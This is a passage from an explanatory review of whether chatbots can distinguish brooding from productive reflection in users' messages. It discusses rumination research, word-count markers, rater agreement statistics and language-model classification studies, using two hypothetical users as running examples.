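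Distance is hard to detect in either user's messages. Both write "I", as nearly everyone does, but a person can write "I" while picturing the scene from the far side of the table. Cova and colleagues also note that distancing can become a chronic way of avoiding a problem, so a calm, detached message doesn't prove that the thinking is useful.

### Being able to stop

People who ruminate a lot when depressed say they start without meaning to and can't control it. Watkins and Roberts explain this as a habit. Most people dwell on a problem when something important is going badly. If that happens often enough while they feel low, the low mood itself begins to trigger the dwelling, whether or not there is anything to solve. Such habits persist even when people know they do no good, so Colin might agree that his thinking is pointless and still be unable to stop.

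Weak control over attention might also keep people ruminating. Some experiments tested this by having people practise a frustrating exercise in which they hear a stream of digits and keep adding the last two. Depressed patients and students prone to rumination brooded less after this training. Four studies using a different exercise found no reduction in rumination, but they could not test the idea because that exercise did not improve control either. In some experiments, rumination also impaired control, so weak control may be a result of brooding as well as a cause.

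An assistant cannot tell from three messages in a week whether Colin or Ruth could stop, so it would have to ask. People absorbed in a solvable problem often dislike being interrupted, so wanting to continue does not mean that someone is unable to stop.

### Getting somewhere

In the goal-based account of rumination, a worry about a goal recurs until the person makes enough progress towards the goal or gives it up. Watkins and Roberts describe an experiment in which people who had focused on an unresolved goal ruminated more over the next 30 to 60 minutes than people who had focused on a resolved one. Repeated thinking can therefore be an ordinary response to an unresolved goal.

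Watkins reviews a study of first-year law students in which getting stuck on a stressful problem and fantasising that it would go away both predicted more depression 13 weeks later. Mentally rehearsing the steps to a solution predicted less depression. Similarly, in experiments on exams, students who repeatedly imagined the steps towards a high grade studied more and did better than students who imagined having the grade.

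Even regret can be useful when it identifies something a person can change. In one study, students imagined how a bad academic result might have turned out better. Mildly to moderately depressed students tended to think of specific things they could have controlled, while severely depressed students blamed their own character more. Ruth regrets having no figures ready, so she knows what to bring next time, whereas Colin's wish that the interview "had gone better" doesn't include anything he could change.

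Colin and Ruth differ most clearly in their progress, but Ruth's plan on Friday is weaker evidence than it looks. Lyubomirsky and Tkach describe dysphoric students who ruminated and still came up with good solutions to their problems, such as "study harder", but were less likely to carry them out. Ruth could also fail to act on "I'll ask for a team to lead".

The other way to end the thinking is to let go of the goal. If Colin decides that he never much wanted to manage people, he still has no plan, but the question may stop coming back. Some goals, such as never feeling unhappy, almost have to be given up because nobody can reach them. In one experiment, people ruminated more about failing an impossible anagram task if the room had motivational posters and the experimenter had stressed staying positive.

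### The feeling of insight

The induction experiments give reason to distrust what people say when asked whether their thinking is helping, although asking would be the simplest test. Watkins and Roberts cite a 1993 study by Lyubomirsky and Nolen-Hoeksema in which ruminators reported gaining insight into their problems, but other experiments show that rumination makes people worse at solving them. Colin and Ruth might therefore both say that their thinking is helping, and we could not tell them apart by asking.

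What people say about their own thinking can still be useful. Funk's participants rated how stuck they felt, and their ratings predicted later depression. People can probably report that a thought keeps intruding more reliably than they can judge whether it has taught them anything. Lyubomirsky and Tkach also report that ruminators are less satisfied with their plans and less committed to them, which is surprising given their sense of insight. Asking "What will you do, and how sure are you?" may therefore be more useful than asking "Do you understand it better now?"

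Beliefs about repeated thinking may help keep it going. Someone who expects dwelling on a problem to produce an answer has a reason to start, and a feeling of insight would seem to confirm that expectation. In *Mechanics of Mindfulness*, Jackson and Jones (2025) surveyed 178 adults about such beliefs, including that worry is useful and that it is uncontrollable. People who held these beliefs more strongly also ruminated more, and the link was stronger for brooding than for reflection.

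That fits the idea but is weak evidence for it. The survey measured beliefs and brooding only once, so the brooding may have led to the beliefs. The questionnaire also grouped the belief that worry is helpful together with beliefs that it is dangerous, and its positive items were about worry rather than rumination. Most respondents had some experience of meditation, so they may not be typical.

### Hard cases

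Colin and Ruth have suffered an ordinary setback that at least one of them can do something about. Each feature is unreliable for some other kinds of trouble.

The test of progress does not work for recent grief. A widow who writes every night about her husband has no problem to solve, and "Why did he have to die?" is as abstract as anything Colin writes. A rule based on either feature would class much normal mourning as brooding. But rumination can still be harmful during grief. Among relatives who had cared for a dying family member, those with a more ruminative style were more depressed six months after the death, even after researchers allowed for initial depression, social support and other stresses. In another study of bereaved adults, rumination predicted more avoidance six months later, which partly explained their symptoms at a year. Perhaps an AI should look for whether the widow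 is gradually able to face the loss, which it can't judge from one night's message.

After trauma, the signs most likely to mislead are whether a person views the event from a distance and whether they can stop thinking about it. On one view of recovery, memories keep intruding until the person has reconciled the event with what they believed about the world, so unwanted thoughts may be part of getting better. Cova and colleagues also point out that some trauma therapies depend on reliving the event in the first person. Putting the experience into words can help too. In a month-long journal study, people who wrote about both their thoughts and feelings about a stressful event reported more personal growth than those who wrote only about their feelings.

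Yet dwelling on trauma can also be harmful. *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* cites studies in which rumination about a trauma predicted persistent PTSD over periods of six months to three years. Whether people think concretely or abstractly seems to distinguish helpful from harmful thinking about trauma better than distance does. In an experiment with a distressing film, people who thought about it concretely had fewer intrusive memories than those who thought about it abstractly or were distracted.

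Watkins and Roberts also describe a study of early therapy sessions in which researchers observed what patients said, which is close to a chatbot's situation. Patients who later responded poorly had more often returned to the same themes and asked "why" and "what if". Those signs had some predictive value among people already in treatment for PTSD, but that doesn't show they would work for anyone who mentions something terrible.

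Recognizing a pattern of injustice requires abstract thinking. Suppose Colin's employer routinely passes over people his age. The question "Why does this always happen to me?" then has a true answer, which he can find only by comparing several decisions over eight years. A rule that directs him back to the details of one interview would distract him from the pattern, and an AI following it might also treat his accurate belief as distorted.

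Colin could have a sound case and still make himself ill by dwelling on it. Ciesla and Roberts found that rumination and negative thoughts are distinct, so a thought can be both true and harmful to dwell on. In a meta-analysis of 43 experiments, getting people to ruminate raised their heart rate and blood pressure, and angry rumination had a stronger effect than sad rumination.

Someone who decides to make a complaint against a company will have to go back over the same grievance many times. They need dates and old emails, and they should think about how the company will reply. The repetition and gloomy content would count as signs of harmful rumination, but preparing the complaint requires both.

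Some people even do better when they imagine what could go wrong. Watkins reviews work on defensive pessimists, who prepare by expecting things to go badly. In a dart-throwing task, they did best after imagining possible mistakes and how to correct them, and significantly worse after relaxing or picturing a perfect performance. In the complaint example, concrete detail is at first a correct sign that the thinking is helpful, but the detail can continue after the thinking stops helping, since a tenth draft full of dates may be no closer to being sent than the fourth.

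Someone who returns to one topic every day looks worst on a simple count of repetitions, even if they get further each time. If Ruth wrote every evening for a month and began each message with how much it still hurt, any single message could pass for brooding. Only comparing the messages would show that she was gathering figures, talking to her manager and taking on a small team.

However, change from one message to the next is not enough to make repeated thinking helpful. Colin could produce a new theory about himself every night, blaming his manner on Monday and his schooling on Tuesday. Each might feel like an insight, but if none of them affects what he does or lets him stop thinking about the matter, he has made no progress.

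### What shows in a message, and what shows only later

The features differ in how soon anyone could see them, which limits what a chatbot could learn from them.

| When it shows | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| In one message | Abstract questions, harsh self-judgement, a specific next step | Grief and real injustice also prompt abstract questions, and a plan may come to nothing |
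| Over several messages | Whether the question, explanation or plan moves on | New theories can look like progress, and mourning may show little movement |
| In later outcomes | Whether the person acted, let the matter go, or became less distressed | Circumstances may change for other reasons, and the user may not report back |

Two features do not fit neatly into the table: whether people can stop the repeated thinking, and whether they picture events through their own eyes or as an observer would. Both are part of people's experience and may never show in what they write, however many messages they send.

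Of the signs in a single message, self-judgement and abstraction have the best experimental support, but that support concerns averages. The experiments show that leading people to think abstractly tends to make things worse, but they don't show that a person who writes an abstract sentence is thinking that way or will come to harm. A concrete message doesn't guarantee productive reflection either, since Ruth can write a sensible one and then do nothing about it.

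To call repeated thinking helpful or harmful is to judge its consequences. A sequence of messages gives better evidence of those than a single message, because it may show whether the thinking is progressing. But Ruth's messages will have looked like progress all along even if she gets her team and still lies awake over the interview.

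## What a person's words reveal

If rumination changed the words people choose, a program could look for it by counting words, without understanding what people meant. Psychologists have tried this on interviews, written memories and recordings of people thinking aloud. People who ruminate more say "I" more often and use more negative words, but so do distressed people in general, and neither habit is known to distinguish brooding from reflection. Trained readers who judge whole passages recognise rumination fairly well, but reflection less well.

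### Counting words in an interview

The most thorough search for such markers is *Perseverative thinking is associated with features of spoken language* (Stade, Ungar and colleagues, 2023). "Perseverative thinking" is their name for repetitive negative thinking. They interviewed 188 adults in Philadelphia, of whom 148 had major depression or generalized anxiety disorder (persistent, excessive worry) and 40 had no history of mental disorder. The interviewer asked what problems each person had been having, then went through areas of life such as family, work and money. People's answers averaged 891 words. About three weeks later, participants filled in four questionnaires on rumination and worry, which the researchers combined into one score.

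The researchers counted words using standard dictionaries that sort vocabulary into categories. They registered their main predictions in advance. The table gives the standardised coefficient for each, adjusted for age and sex, which can be read much like a correlation.

| What the researchers measured | Expected link with repetitive negative thinking | Coefficient | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
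| "I", "me", "my" | More | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.38 |
| Negative emotion words ("bad", "difficult") | More | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.32 |
| Words for reasoning ("know", "but") | More | 0.01 | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| Concrete words | Fewer | −0.12 | −0.26 to 0.02 |
| Comparison words ("like", "more") | More | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.20 |
| Similarity in meaning between sentences | More | 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.26 |
| Past or future words, relative to present ones | More | 0.07 | −0.08 to 0.21 |

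Only the first two links were statistically significant. The researchers also expected worriers to talk more about the future and ruminators more about the past, but found neither pattern.

The failed predictions are the ones that might have helped with Colin and Ruth. Brooding is supposed to be abstract and repetitive and to compare the person with a standard, but none of these features showed up reliably in the counts. The two markers that did, self-reference and negative emotion, would appear in both brooding and painful reflection.

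The study couldn't test that directly because it used the total score from the standard rumination questionnaire, without separating the brooding statements from the reflection ones. It also left out the half of the Rumination-Reflection Questionnaire that measures reflection. People who say "I" a lot may therefore brood more, reflect more, or both.

The failed markers may still be useful. With 188 people, the study had about a 79% chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.20 and could easily have missed a smaller one. Some of the measures were also crude. For example, the words that contributed most to the concreteness score were "I", "um" and "a", which have little to do with whether someone is asking "why me?" or "what next?". Stade and colleagues also suggest that answering an interviewer's questions may make people more concrete than they are when ruminating alone.

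The interview format probably created at least one marker. In a wider search of all word categories, people with higher scores used fewer negations such as "not" and "no" (−0.26), a link as strong as the one for "I". This is probably because the interviewer asked about one possible difficulty after another, and people with few problems kept answering "no". Chatbot users aren't answering a checklist, so we would not expect this marker to apply to them.

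### What a correlation of 0.37 allows

Stade and colleagues then combined all 93 word features in a regression, a statistical model that gives each feature a weight and is far simpler than the neural networks behind chatbots. On participants left out of the fitting, the model accounted for 14% of the variation in self-reported questionnaire scores. Its estimates therefore had a correlation of about 0.37 (the square root of 0.14) with those scores.

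That is useful for comparing groups. If two groups of 100 people differ by one standard deviation in their average language scores, their average questionnaire scores should differ by about 0.37 standard deviations. That difference is nearly three times the typical error from chance in groups of that size.

The language score is much less useful for judging one person. If someone picks two participants at random and guesses that the one with the higher language score ruminates or worries more, the guess will be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This assumes that the language scores and the rumination or worry scores both follow a bell curve. When the model estimates one person's rumination or worry score, its typical error is only about 7% smaller than if it ignored the language and always guessed the average.

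Results for ordinary chatbot users could well be worse. The researchers deliberately recruited both people with a diagnosis and people with no history of disorder, which widened the spread of scores and made a correlation easier to find. All their heaviest ruminators and worriers had depression or generalized anxiety disorder, so the findings may not apply to someone like Colin, who might just be having a bad month.

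It is also unclear what the model measures. Its estimates correlated at 0.41 with the severity of generalized anxiety disorder and at 0.37 with clinicians' ratings of depressive symptoms, about as strongly as with the thinking style they were meant to measure. The researchers accept that the model could be detecting depression, anxiety or a stressful life.

### Why distress raises both counts

It makes sense that people use "I" and negative words more when they are distressed. They have a reason to focus on themselves and something unpleasant to describe, whether they are reflecting productively or ruminating. For the same reason, how often they use these words can also depend on the topic.

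In *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026) show that the link between people's language and their depressive symptoms depends on what they are writing about. They asked 457 students to write for three minutes about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of, with suitable music playing. In the sad stories, students with more depressive symptoms used "I" slightly more (a correlation of 0.15) and wrote in a more negative tone (0.17). Neither link was significant in the happy stories.

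First-person pronoun use varied more with topic than with depression. These pronouns made up 10.5% of the words in sad stories and 8.3% in happy ones. That gap is nearly four times the difference associated with one standard deviation of depressive symptoms among the students writing sad stories. A program that compared Colin's messages about the promotion with his messages about a holiday would mostly detect the change of subject.

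The pronoun count also correlates with cognitive performance. For *Repetitive negative thinking moderates the association between self-referential thoughts and cognition* (2026), Solé-Padullés, Perera-Cruz and colleagues recorded 110 healthy people aged 65 and over thinking aloud. Those who used a larger share of self-related words did worse on tests of memory and of executive functions (the skills used to plan and control one's thinking). The link with memory depended on how much people ruminated, and the link with executive functions depended on how much they worried. Even with this connection to rumination, a high count of self-related words could mean several different things.

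The counts are almost useless for Colin and Ruth. Colin uses "I" or "me" nine times in his 65 words, and Ruth uses "I" eight times, including "I've" and "I'll". Colin has four clearly negative words ("awful", "miserable", "wrong" and "hurts"). Ruth has the same four plus "lost", which the dictionaries list as a sadness word, although she uses it only to explain which question lost her the job. Colin is slightly more likely to be the ruminator by the first count, and Ruth is by the second.

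Colin and Ruth haven't written enough for such a count anyway. Stade and colleagues left out anyone who spoke fewer than 200 words, and Tuck and colleagues dropped stories of 40 words or fewer. Their longest messages, Colin's and Ruth's, have 23 words each. At that length, one extra "I" changes the percentage by more than four points, about as much as the typical spread between students in the writing study.

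### Words for causes and insight

Words such as "because", "realise" and "understand" look more promising, since they suggest that someone is working something out. Research on expressive writing, in which people write about upsetting experiences, has linked causal and insight words to benefits. But other researchers have proposed broadly the same words as a sign of rumination, reasoning plausibly that ruminators also search for causes.

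Stade and colleagues expected the second pattern but found no link, with a coefficient of 0.01. This result is inconclusive because the category was very broad. Its most frequent words in the interviews were "but", "know" and "not", two of which have no particular connection with insight. People also had many questions to get through, which may have left little room for explanations.

One subgroup of this family contains words about how things might be or should be, such as "would", "want" and "if". Earlier research on social media posts had found more of these words among depressed people. In the interviews, people who scored higher on repetitive negative thinking tended to use fewer of them. Because the association reversed between social media and interviews, we can't assume these words would work as a marker in a chat.

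Even a better dictionary would have trouble with causal words such as "because". Ruth writes that she lost the panel "because I had no figures ready". If Colin had written that he lost the job "because I'm useless", he would have received the same score for "because". The explanation that follows the word is more informative, as is whether the person repeats it later. Counting causal words over several weeks would not help much either, since the count would not distinguish a user who repeats one explanation from a user who finds new ones.

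### Thinking aloud

Interviews show how people talk when someone asks them questions. To get closer to how people think, some researchers leave them alone in a room with a microphone and ask them to say whatever comes to mind.

In *The think aloud paradigm reveals differences in the content, dynamics and conceptual scope* (2021), Raffaelli, Mills and colleagues had two groups of students think aloud for ten minutes. The second group, 51 people, also filled in the brooding questionnaire. The researchers split each recording into thoughts, about 29 per person, and rated how positive or negative each was. They also ran a word count.

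Students who brooded more used more negative words (0.32), more words about the past (0.36) and more first-person pronouns (0.31). But brooding was not significantly linked to how much raters judged each thought to be about the student (0.19). Saying "I" seems somewhat different from thinking about oneself, since a sentence like "I think it's going to rain" is about the weather.

In the recordings, students who brooded more also had longer negative thoughts and were less likely to move from a negative thought to a positive one. Their negative thoughts tended to be closer in meaning to everything they said afterwards. But they were no more likely than other students to follow one negative thought with another.

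The model that combined content and sequence accounted for about 36% of the variation in brooding. This figure isn't comparable with Stade's 14%, because Raffaelli and colleagues chose most of their predictors for having already correlated with brooding in these 51 students, then measured the model's fit on the same students. The model also included people's own reports of how much they had censored themselves and how typical their thoughts were. The researchers say that many of their results would probably not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. They did not analyse reflection scores, so a student who reflected a great deal might have produced similar recordings.

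Their study captured ordinary idle thought. *Rumination Out Loud?* (Int-Veen, Fallgatter and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens just after a bad experience, in this case one close to Colin's and Ruth's. The researchers recorded 58 healthy adults thinking aloud for ten minutes, then put them through a mock job interview. Participants had to talk about their strengths in front of two interviewers in white coats who neither smiled nor nodded, then count backwards in steps of 13, starting again after every mistake. Afterwards they thought aloud for another ten minutes.

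On the questionnaires, people reported more rumination and more negative feelings after the interview. An automatic sentiment score, which measures the balance of positive and negative words, showed no significant change. The score was lower overall in people with a strong tendency to ruminate, so it reflected a difference between people but not the change they reported after the interview.

The word list behind the score had only about 3,450 entries, with gaps for feelings such as guilt, and could not be used to detect sarcasm. A participant who said "they just stared at me, and I had to start over" might not have used any word on the list. Two of the researchers therefore also read the transcripts and rated each from 0 (not present) to 4 (strongly present) on four scales: rehashing a bad performance, speculating about negative consequences, focusing on negative feelings, and reflection.

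The readers found changes that the sentiment score did not capture. Their ratings rose after the interview on the first three scales, but their ratings of reflection did not change significantly. The table shows how each scale correlated with participants' self-reported rumination.

| What the readers rated | Before the interview | After the interview | Change from before to after |
|---|---|---|---|
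| Rehashing a bad performance | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Speculating about consequences | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Focusing on negative feelings | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Reflection | 0.22 | 0.05 | −0.20 |

None of the correlations after the interview was significant, nor were any of those for reflection. The readers' ratings of the second recording did not reliably show who was ruminating most then, but changes in a person's ratings matched changes in that person's rumination much more closely. If this holds up, an assistant would do better to compare Colin with his own earlier messages than with other users. The pattern is odd, though, and needs repeating in more people.

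The rise in the readers' ratings is also weaker evidence than it looks. The first scale was almost bound to go up, because participants could not rehash the interview before it happened. All the participants went through the stress test, so there was no comparison group to show what a second recording would have contained without it.

Talking may also have reduced the rumination that the researchers were trying to measure. Rumination rose less than in an earlier study by the same group, in which people rested in silence. Int-Veen and colleagues suggest that putting thoughts into words may have helped people regulate their feelings, and one participant remarked that talking, or writing, empties the mind a bit. A comparison between two separate studies is weak evidence for that. Still, writing to a chatbot could change a user's brooding, so the messages may not be a neutral record of it.

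### How far two readers agree

Ratings like these are useful only if different readers give similar ones. The usual check is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. This correction matters because two readers can often agree by luck when one answer is much more common than the other.

Suppose two readers each sort 100 messages and each label 20 of them as brooding. They agree on 12 brooding messages and on 72 others, so they agree 84% of the time. But two readers who handed out the same number of labels at random would agree on about 4 brooding messages and 64 others, or 68%. Kappa divides the agreement gained over chance by the most that anyone could have gained:

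(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Int-Veen's study used a weighted kappa, which suits a scale from 0 to 4 because it treats a disagreement between 2 and 3 as less serious than one between 0 and 4.

The two readers' agreement on the four scales, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. At 0.71, they mostly agreed about a transcript. At 0.38, they achieved little more than a third of the possible improvement over chance, even though both were specialists who had designed the study together. They averaged their ratings, which removes some of the noise. But if experts disagree this much over ten minutes of speech, anyone testing whether a model can label a short message correctly has no reliable set of answers to compare it with.

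High agreement between readers wouldn't prove them right, either. In *The effects of rumination on mood and intrusive memories*, an experiment with distressing videos, raters scored people's notes for unproductive thinking, which included "why" and "what if" questions and other thoughts not directed at a solution. Two raters could agree on which notes contained "why" and still be wrong about which thinking was unproductive.

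### What observers can code in therapy

Psychotherapy researchers have more experience judging how people talk about their problems, and they can check their judgements against how patients fare later. For *In-session rumination during CBT for depression*, Kennedy (2020) trained students to watch recorded sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The students rated how far each patient talked about problems in a repetitive, negative and passive way, and for how long. The ratings covered 57 first sessions and 45 eighth sessions from 63 patients.

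The students agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation above 0.69. This measure plays the same role for numerical scores as kappa does for categories. Clinicians later rated patients who had ruminated more in the sessions as more severely depressed, but these patients did not report more symptoms themselves. Rumination also did not predict how well patient and therapist worked together.

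The difference between clinicians' and patients' reports casts some doubt on the result. A patient who keeps repeating gloomy thoughts may seem more depressed to both a student observer and a clinician, and their ratings would then partly reflect the same impression. Still, the result fits the trauma therapy study described by Watkins and Roberts, in which patients who kept returning to the same themes responded less well. Kennedy also cites a 1997 study in which ratings of ruminative thoughts in interviews with bereaved partners predicted their later distress.

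These ratings all measure thinking that goes badly, but researchers of experiential therapy, which works directly with clients' feelings, have tried to define what productive work with feelings looks like. Raters using one of their schemes judge whether clients attend to a feeling, put it into words, express it in a way that matches it, accept it, keep it manageable, take an active part in dealing with it and distinguish it from other feelings. Among 74 clients with depression, those who scored higher on this scheme in the middle of therapy improved more. The scores predicted improvement even after the researchers allowed for how strongly clients expressed emotion and how well they got on with the therapist, neither of which predicted it independently.

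This is the clearest reason to doubt that counting emotional words will ever be enough. Two clients can express equally strong sadness, and what matters is how they handle it. The scheme also fits Colin and Ruth better than any word count does, since both are sad but only Ruth is taking an active part in dealing with it. (A reader would still have trouble scoring how well she accepts or manages her sadness from three short messages.)

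Other therapy research has similar findings. *Undoing Self‐Contempt in Borderline Personality Disorder*, a 2026 paper, cites three meta-analyses linking clients' emotional processing during sessions with better outcomes across different types of therapy. *Depth of emotional experiencing and outcome in therapy with young people* reports that how deeply clients explored their feelings accounted for about 12% of the variation in outcome, after adjustment for how they were doing at the start. Clients who gained depth during therapy did better, but those who began with more depth did not. As in Int-Veen's recordings, change within a person was more informative than a comparison between people.

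Kennedy's raters watched whole sessions, so they could hear a patient's tone of voice and see how the patient responded when the therapist tried to move on. A chatbot would have only Colin's typed messages, which don't convey his tone and include no response unless the chatbot asks him something.

Observers' ratings also do not always predict later depression. In a study of 49 adults whose depression had not fully responded to medication, researchers rated therapy sessions that followed a temporary worsening of symptoms. Rumination and avoidance predicted more depression a year later, but only in patients who showed little psychological flexibility, roughly the ability to adapt their thinking and behaviour to the situation.

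Results for traumatised children and teenagers are weaker still. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD*, a systematic review, covers work by Hayes and colleagues, who coded unproductive processing (rumination and avoidance) and productive processing (decentring, or stepping back from one's thoughts) as young people with PTSD recounted their trauma. Neither significantly predicted their symptoms afterwards. An earlier analysis of the same trial looked at sweeping, exaggerated beliefs about oneself, other people or the world, which are close to Colin's "Why does this always happen to me?" Those who voiced more of these beliefs had worse symptoms six months after treatment, but not immediately after it or at nine or twelve months, so the one significant result out of four could easily be chance.

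## Can a model detect the difference in conversation?

A language model can process whole passages, so it might avoid the problems of counting words. Few researchers have tested whether one can distinguish brooding from reflection. In the most direct test, the psychologists who supplied the correct answers often disagreed with one another, which makes the models' scores hard to interpret. Models are better at estimating how low someone feels, but that wouldn't distinguish Colin from Ruth, since both feel low. The signs most likely to distinguish them build up over several conversations, and most of those signs have only been proposed.

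### Three psychologists and three labels

*ReDepress* (Agarwal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) collected posts by 204 Reddit users who had reported a diagnosis of depression and a later improvement. Three clinical psychologists read each user's posts in date order and labelled each post "brooding" (stuck in negative thoughts), "reflection" (analysing past events to understand and learn from them) or "no rumination" (everything else). The labelling guide's example of brooding was "Why do bad things always happen to me?", which Colin could have asked. Its example of reflection was "What can I do differently next time?"

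The three psychologists agreed poorly on the rumination labels, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.17. They agreed more when rating biases in what people noticed (0.39) and read into events (0.29), but only slightly more for biases in what people remembered (0.18). Even so, at least two of the three chose the same rumination label for 92% of posts.

Both figures can hold because three people choosing among three labels will usually produce a majority, unless each picks a different label. If all three picked at random, with each label equally likely, that would happen in 6 of the 27 combinations, so 78% of posts would still have a majority label.

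Psychologists labelling at random would reach a majority slightly more often when one label is common. In the final data, 52% of posts counted as reflection, 25% as brooding and 23% as neither. The table shows what would happen to 100 posts if the psychologists assigned labels at random in those proportions, next to a breakdown that fits the published agreement. That breakdown is an estimate because it assumes that each psychologist used the labels in the same proportions as the final data.

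| Outcome for 100 posts | Random labels | Estimate from the published agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All three psychologists agreed | 17 | 28 |
| Two agreed and one differed | 65 | 64 |
| All three differed | 18 | 8 |

Luck alone would therefore give a majority on 82 posts, and the psychologists reached one on 92. Kappa depends on how many pairs of psychologists agree. Three people form three pairs, so 100 posts give 300 pairs. A unanimous post adds three agreeing pairs and a two-to-one post adds one, which makes 148 agreeing pairs in practice (0.493) and 116 by luck (0.387). Kappa is then:

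(0.493 − 0.387) / (1 − 0.387) = 0.17

The three psychologists split two to one on nearly two-thirds of posts. The instructions probably contributed to this. When a post contained both brooding and reflection, the psychologists had to choose whichever was more prominent. They also had to decide whether the writer was "stuck", which may not show in a single post.

### Scores against disputed labels

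Agarwal and colleagues treated the majority label as correct. They tested four small language models trained on the psychologists' labels and three large general-purpose models given instructions but no examples. The table includes F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.

| Model | Training on the labels | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
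| Qwen 2 (72B) | No | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | No | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | No | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| ClinicalBERT | Yes | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| BERT | Yes | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| MentalBERT | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| MentalRoBERTa | Yes | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A program that always answered "reflection" would be right about 52% of the time. Qwen scored below that baseline, and the best of the large models beat the baseline by only seven points. All three large models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

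It is less clear what "better" would mean. MentalRoBERTa's 76% is how often the model matched the majority vote of a divided panel. It doesn't measure how often the model identified people's thinking correctly, because nobody asked the people who wrote the posts what they had been thinking. The best classifier predicted the panel's vote about as well as a member of the panel would. On the estimate above, one of the psychologists would match the majority label on about 77% of the posts that had one, and even that figure is inflated because her own vote helped decide the label.

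A model with a much higher score might mainly have learned this panel's habits. When the psychologists split two to one, a model that agrees with the dissenter is marked wrong, although the dissenter may be right. Scoring models separately on the unanimous posts, or having them predict how a panel would split, would be more informative. The published scores also combine all three labels, so they don't show how many brooding posts each model missed.

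The labels would be more convincing if they predicted what happened to people later. Agarwal and colleagues report that posts by the 83 users who relapsed leaned more towards brooding than posts by the 121 who did not. But the psychologists marked relapses and rumination in the same file, so knowing that someone had relapsed could have affected how they labelled the posts. The scoring also counted reflection as +1, no rumination as 0 and brooding as −1, which treats reflection as healthier than not dwelling on anything. The questionnaire research does not support that.

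Agarwal and colleagues also added all four psychological labels to a model that predicted relapse from the text. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% at best. If the test group was a fifth of the users, as it was for their simpler models, that means about one more user was classified correctly.

### Beliefs that the words don't show

Even perfect agreement about a text may not show what its writer believes, because two people can write the same thing and believe different things. In *A paper-and-pencil questionnaire outperforms GPT for measuring cognitive vulnerability to depression* (2025), Stallman and Haeffel used data from 930 students. The students had imagined 12 bad events, such as getting a low exam grade, and written down what would have caused each one. They then rated how lasting and wide-ranging each cause was, what it would lead to and what it implied about their worth. These ratings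 make up the Cognitive Style Questionnaire. The students also reported their depressive symptoms at the time and again between four weeks and six months later.

Stallman and Haeffel tested whether GPT, mostly GPT-4, could predict the later symptoms. Of their 30 prompts, 23 included the written explanations and seven included only questionnaire scores. Ratings from four prompts predicted later symptoms after adjustment for initial symptoms, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Two of those four worked again when the researchers reran them on the same students, but neither worked on a new group of students. The questionnaire predicted symptoms in both groups.

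Stallman and Haeffel suggest that the risk of depression depends on whether people think the causes of bad events can change, rather than on how negative their explanations are. Two students in their study gave nearly identical explanations, including not being outgoing enough and not working hard enough. Yet one scored 5.04 and the other 2.46 on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more vulnerability to depression. The researchers conclude that GPT cannot yet judge perceived changeability as well as a questionnaire can.

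This is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. The questionnaire score doesn't isolate changeability because it also covers consequences and self-worth, and the prompts asked GPT for an overall risk score. The questionnaire's advantage was also small. The statistical model explained 37.7% of the variation in later symptoms with the questionnaire score and 37.0% with the ratings from the researchers' unsuccessful first prompt. The study also used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

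The two students are more relevant to a chatbot than the comparison between GPT and the questionnaire. If Colin writes that he interviews badly, he may see that as a permanent fact about himself or as something to practise. The sentence doesn't show which, so even a more capable model couldn't tell from it alone. Stallman and Haeffel's GPT had only finished text to work from, but a chatbot can ask Colin whether he thinks it could change.

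### Scoring mood from open answers

Models do much better when people describe their current state in answer to a direct question. In *Objective quantification of mood states using large language models*, Onysk and Huys (2025) asked 422 people open questions about mood, sleep, energy and other topics from a standard depression questionnaire, and required answers of at least 30 words. A small language model, Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, then used each answer to predict what the person would choose on the matching multiple-choice question. The correlations between its predictions and people's actual choices ranged from 0.52 to 0.84.

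The model could also use these answers to estimate total scores on three questionnaires, including one on anxiety, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. This was an easier task than Stallman and Haeffel's, because people were describing how they felt and the model did not have to predict the future. It generally overestimated how severe people's symptoms were. Its predictions also varied a lot when people had no symptom to report, perhaps because someone who sleeps well can write 30 words about sleep without saying that it isn't a problem.

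A mood score of this kind would not distinguish Colin from Ruth, who sound equally sad. Anyone testing a brooding detector should therefore check that it can tell brooding from reflection in people who are equally distressed.

Ordinary chats also seem to reveal less about mood than answers to direct questions. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed 187,093 conversations donated by 766 ChatGPT users, who had also completed a depression questionnaire. The best model used the kinds of words that users typed. Given one participant with at least moderate symptoms and one without, it would rank the more depressed one higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was a simple statistical model, and a current language model might do better with the same histories. However, most of the conversations had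 nothing to do with mental health, so they may contain little more evidence of depression.

Research on newer models has mostly covered related tasks. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (September 2026) compared language models with mental health experts on written scenarios in which a user's relationship with an AI system had gone wrong. The study reports high agreement about the type of problem, but the models' answers depended largely on explicit wording within single turns, whereas the experts also drew on context from the whole interaction. If the same is true of brooding, models will be weakest at using this wider context, which is the evidence that best distinguishes Colin from Ruth.

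No published study appears to have tested whether a late-2026 model can tell brooding from reflection in real chats. *Automatically detecting trends and open questions from mental health publications* lists as an open question whether rumination can be reliably detected in real time from speech patterns, phone sensors or social media use.

### Signals across turns and sessions

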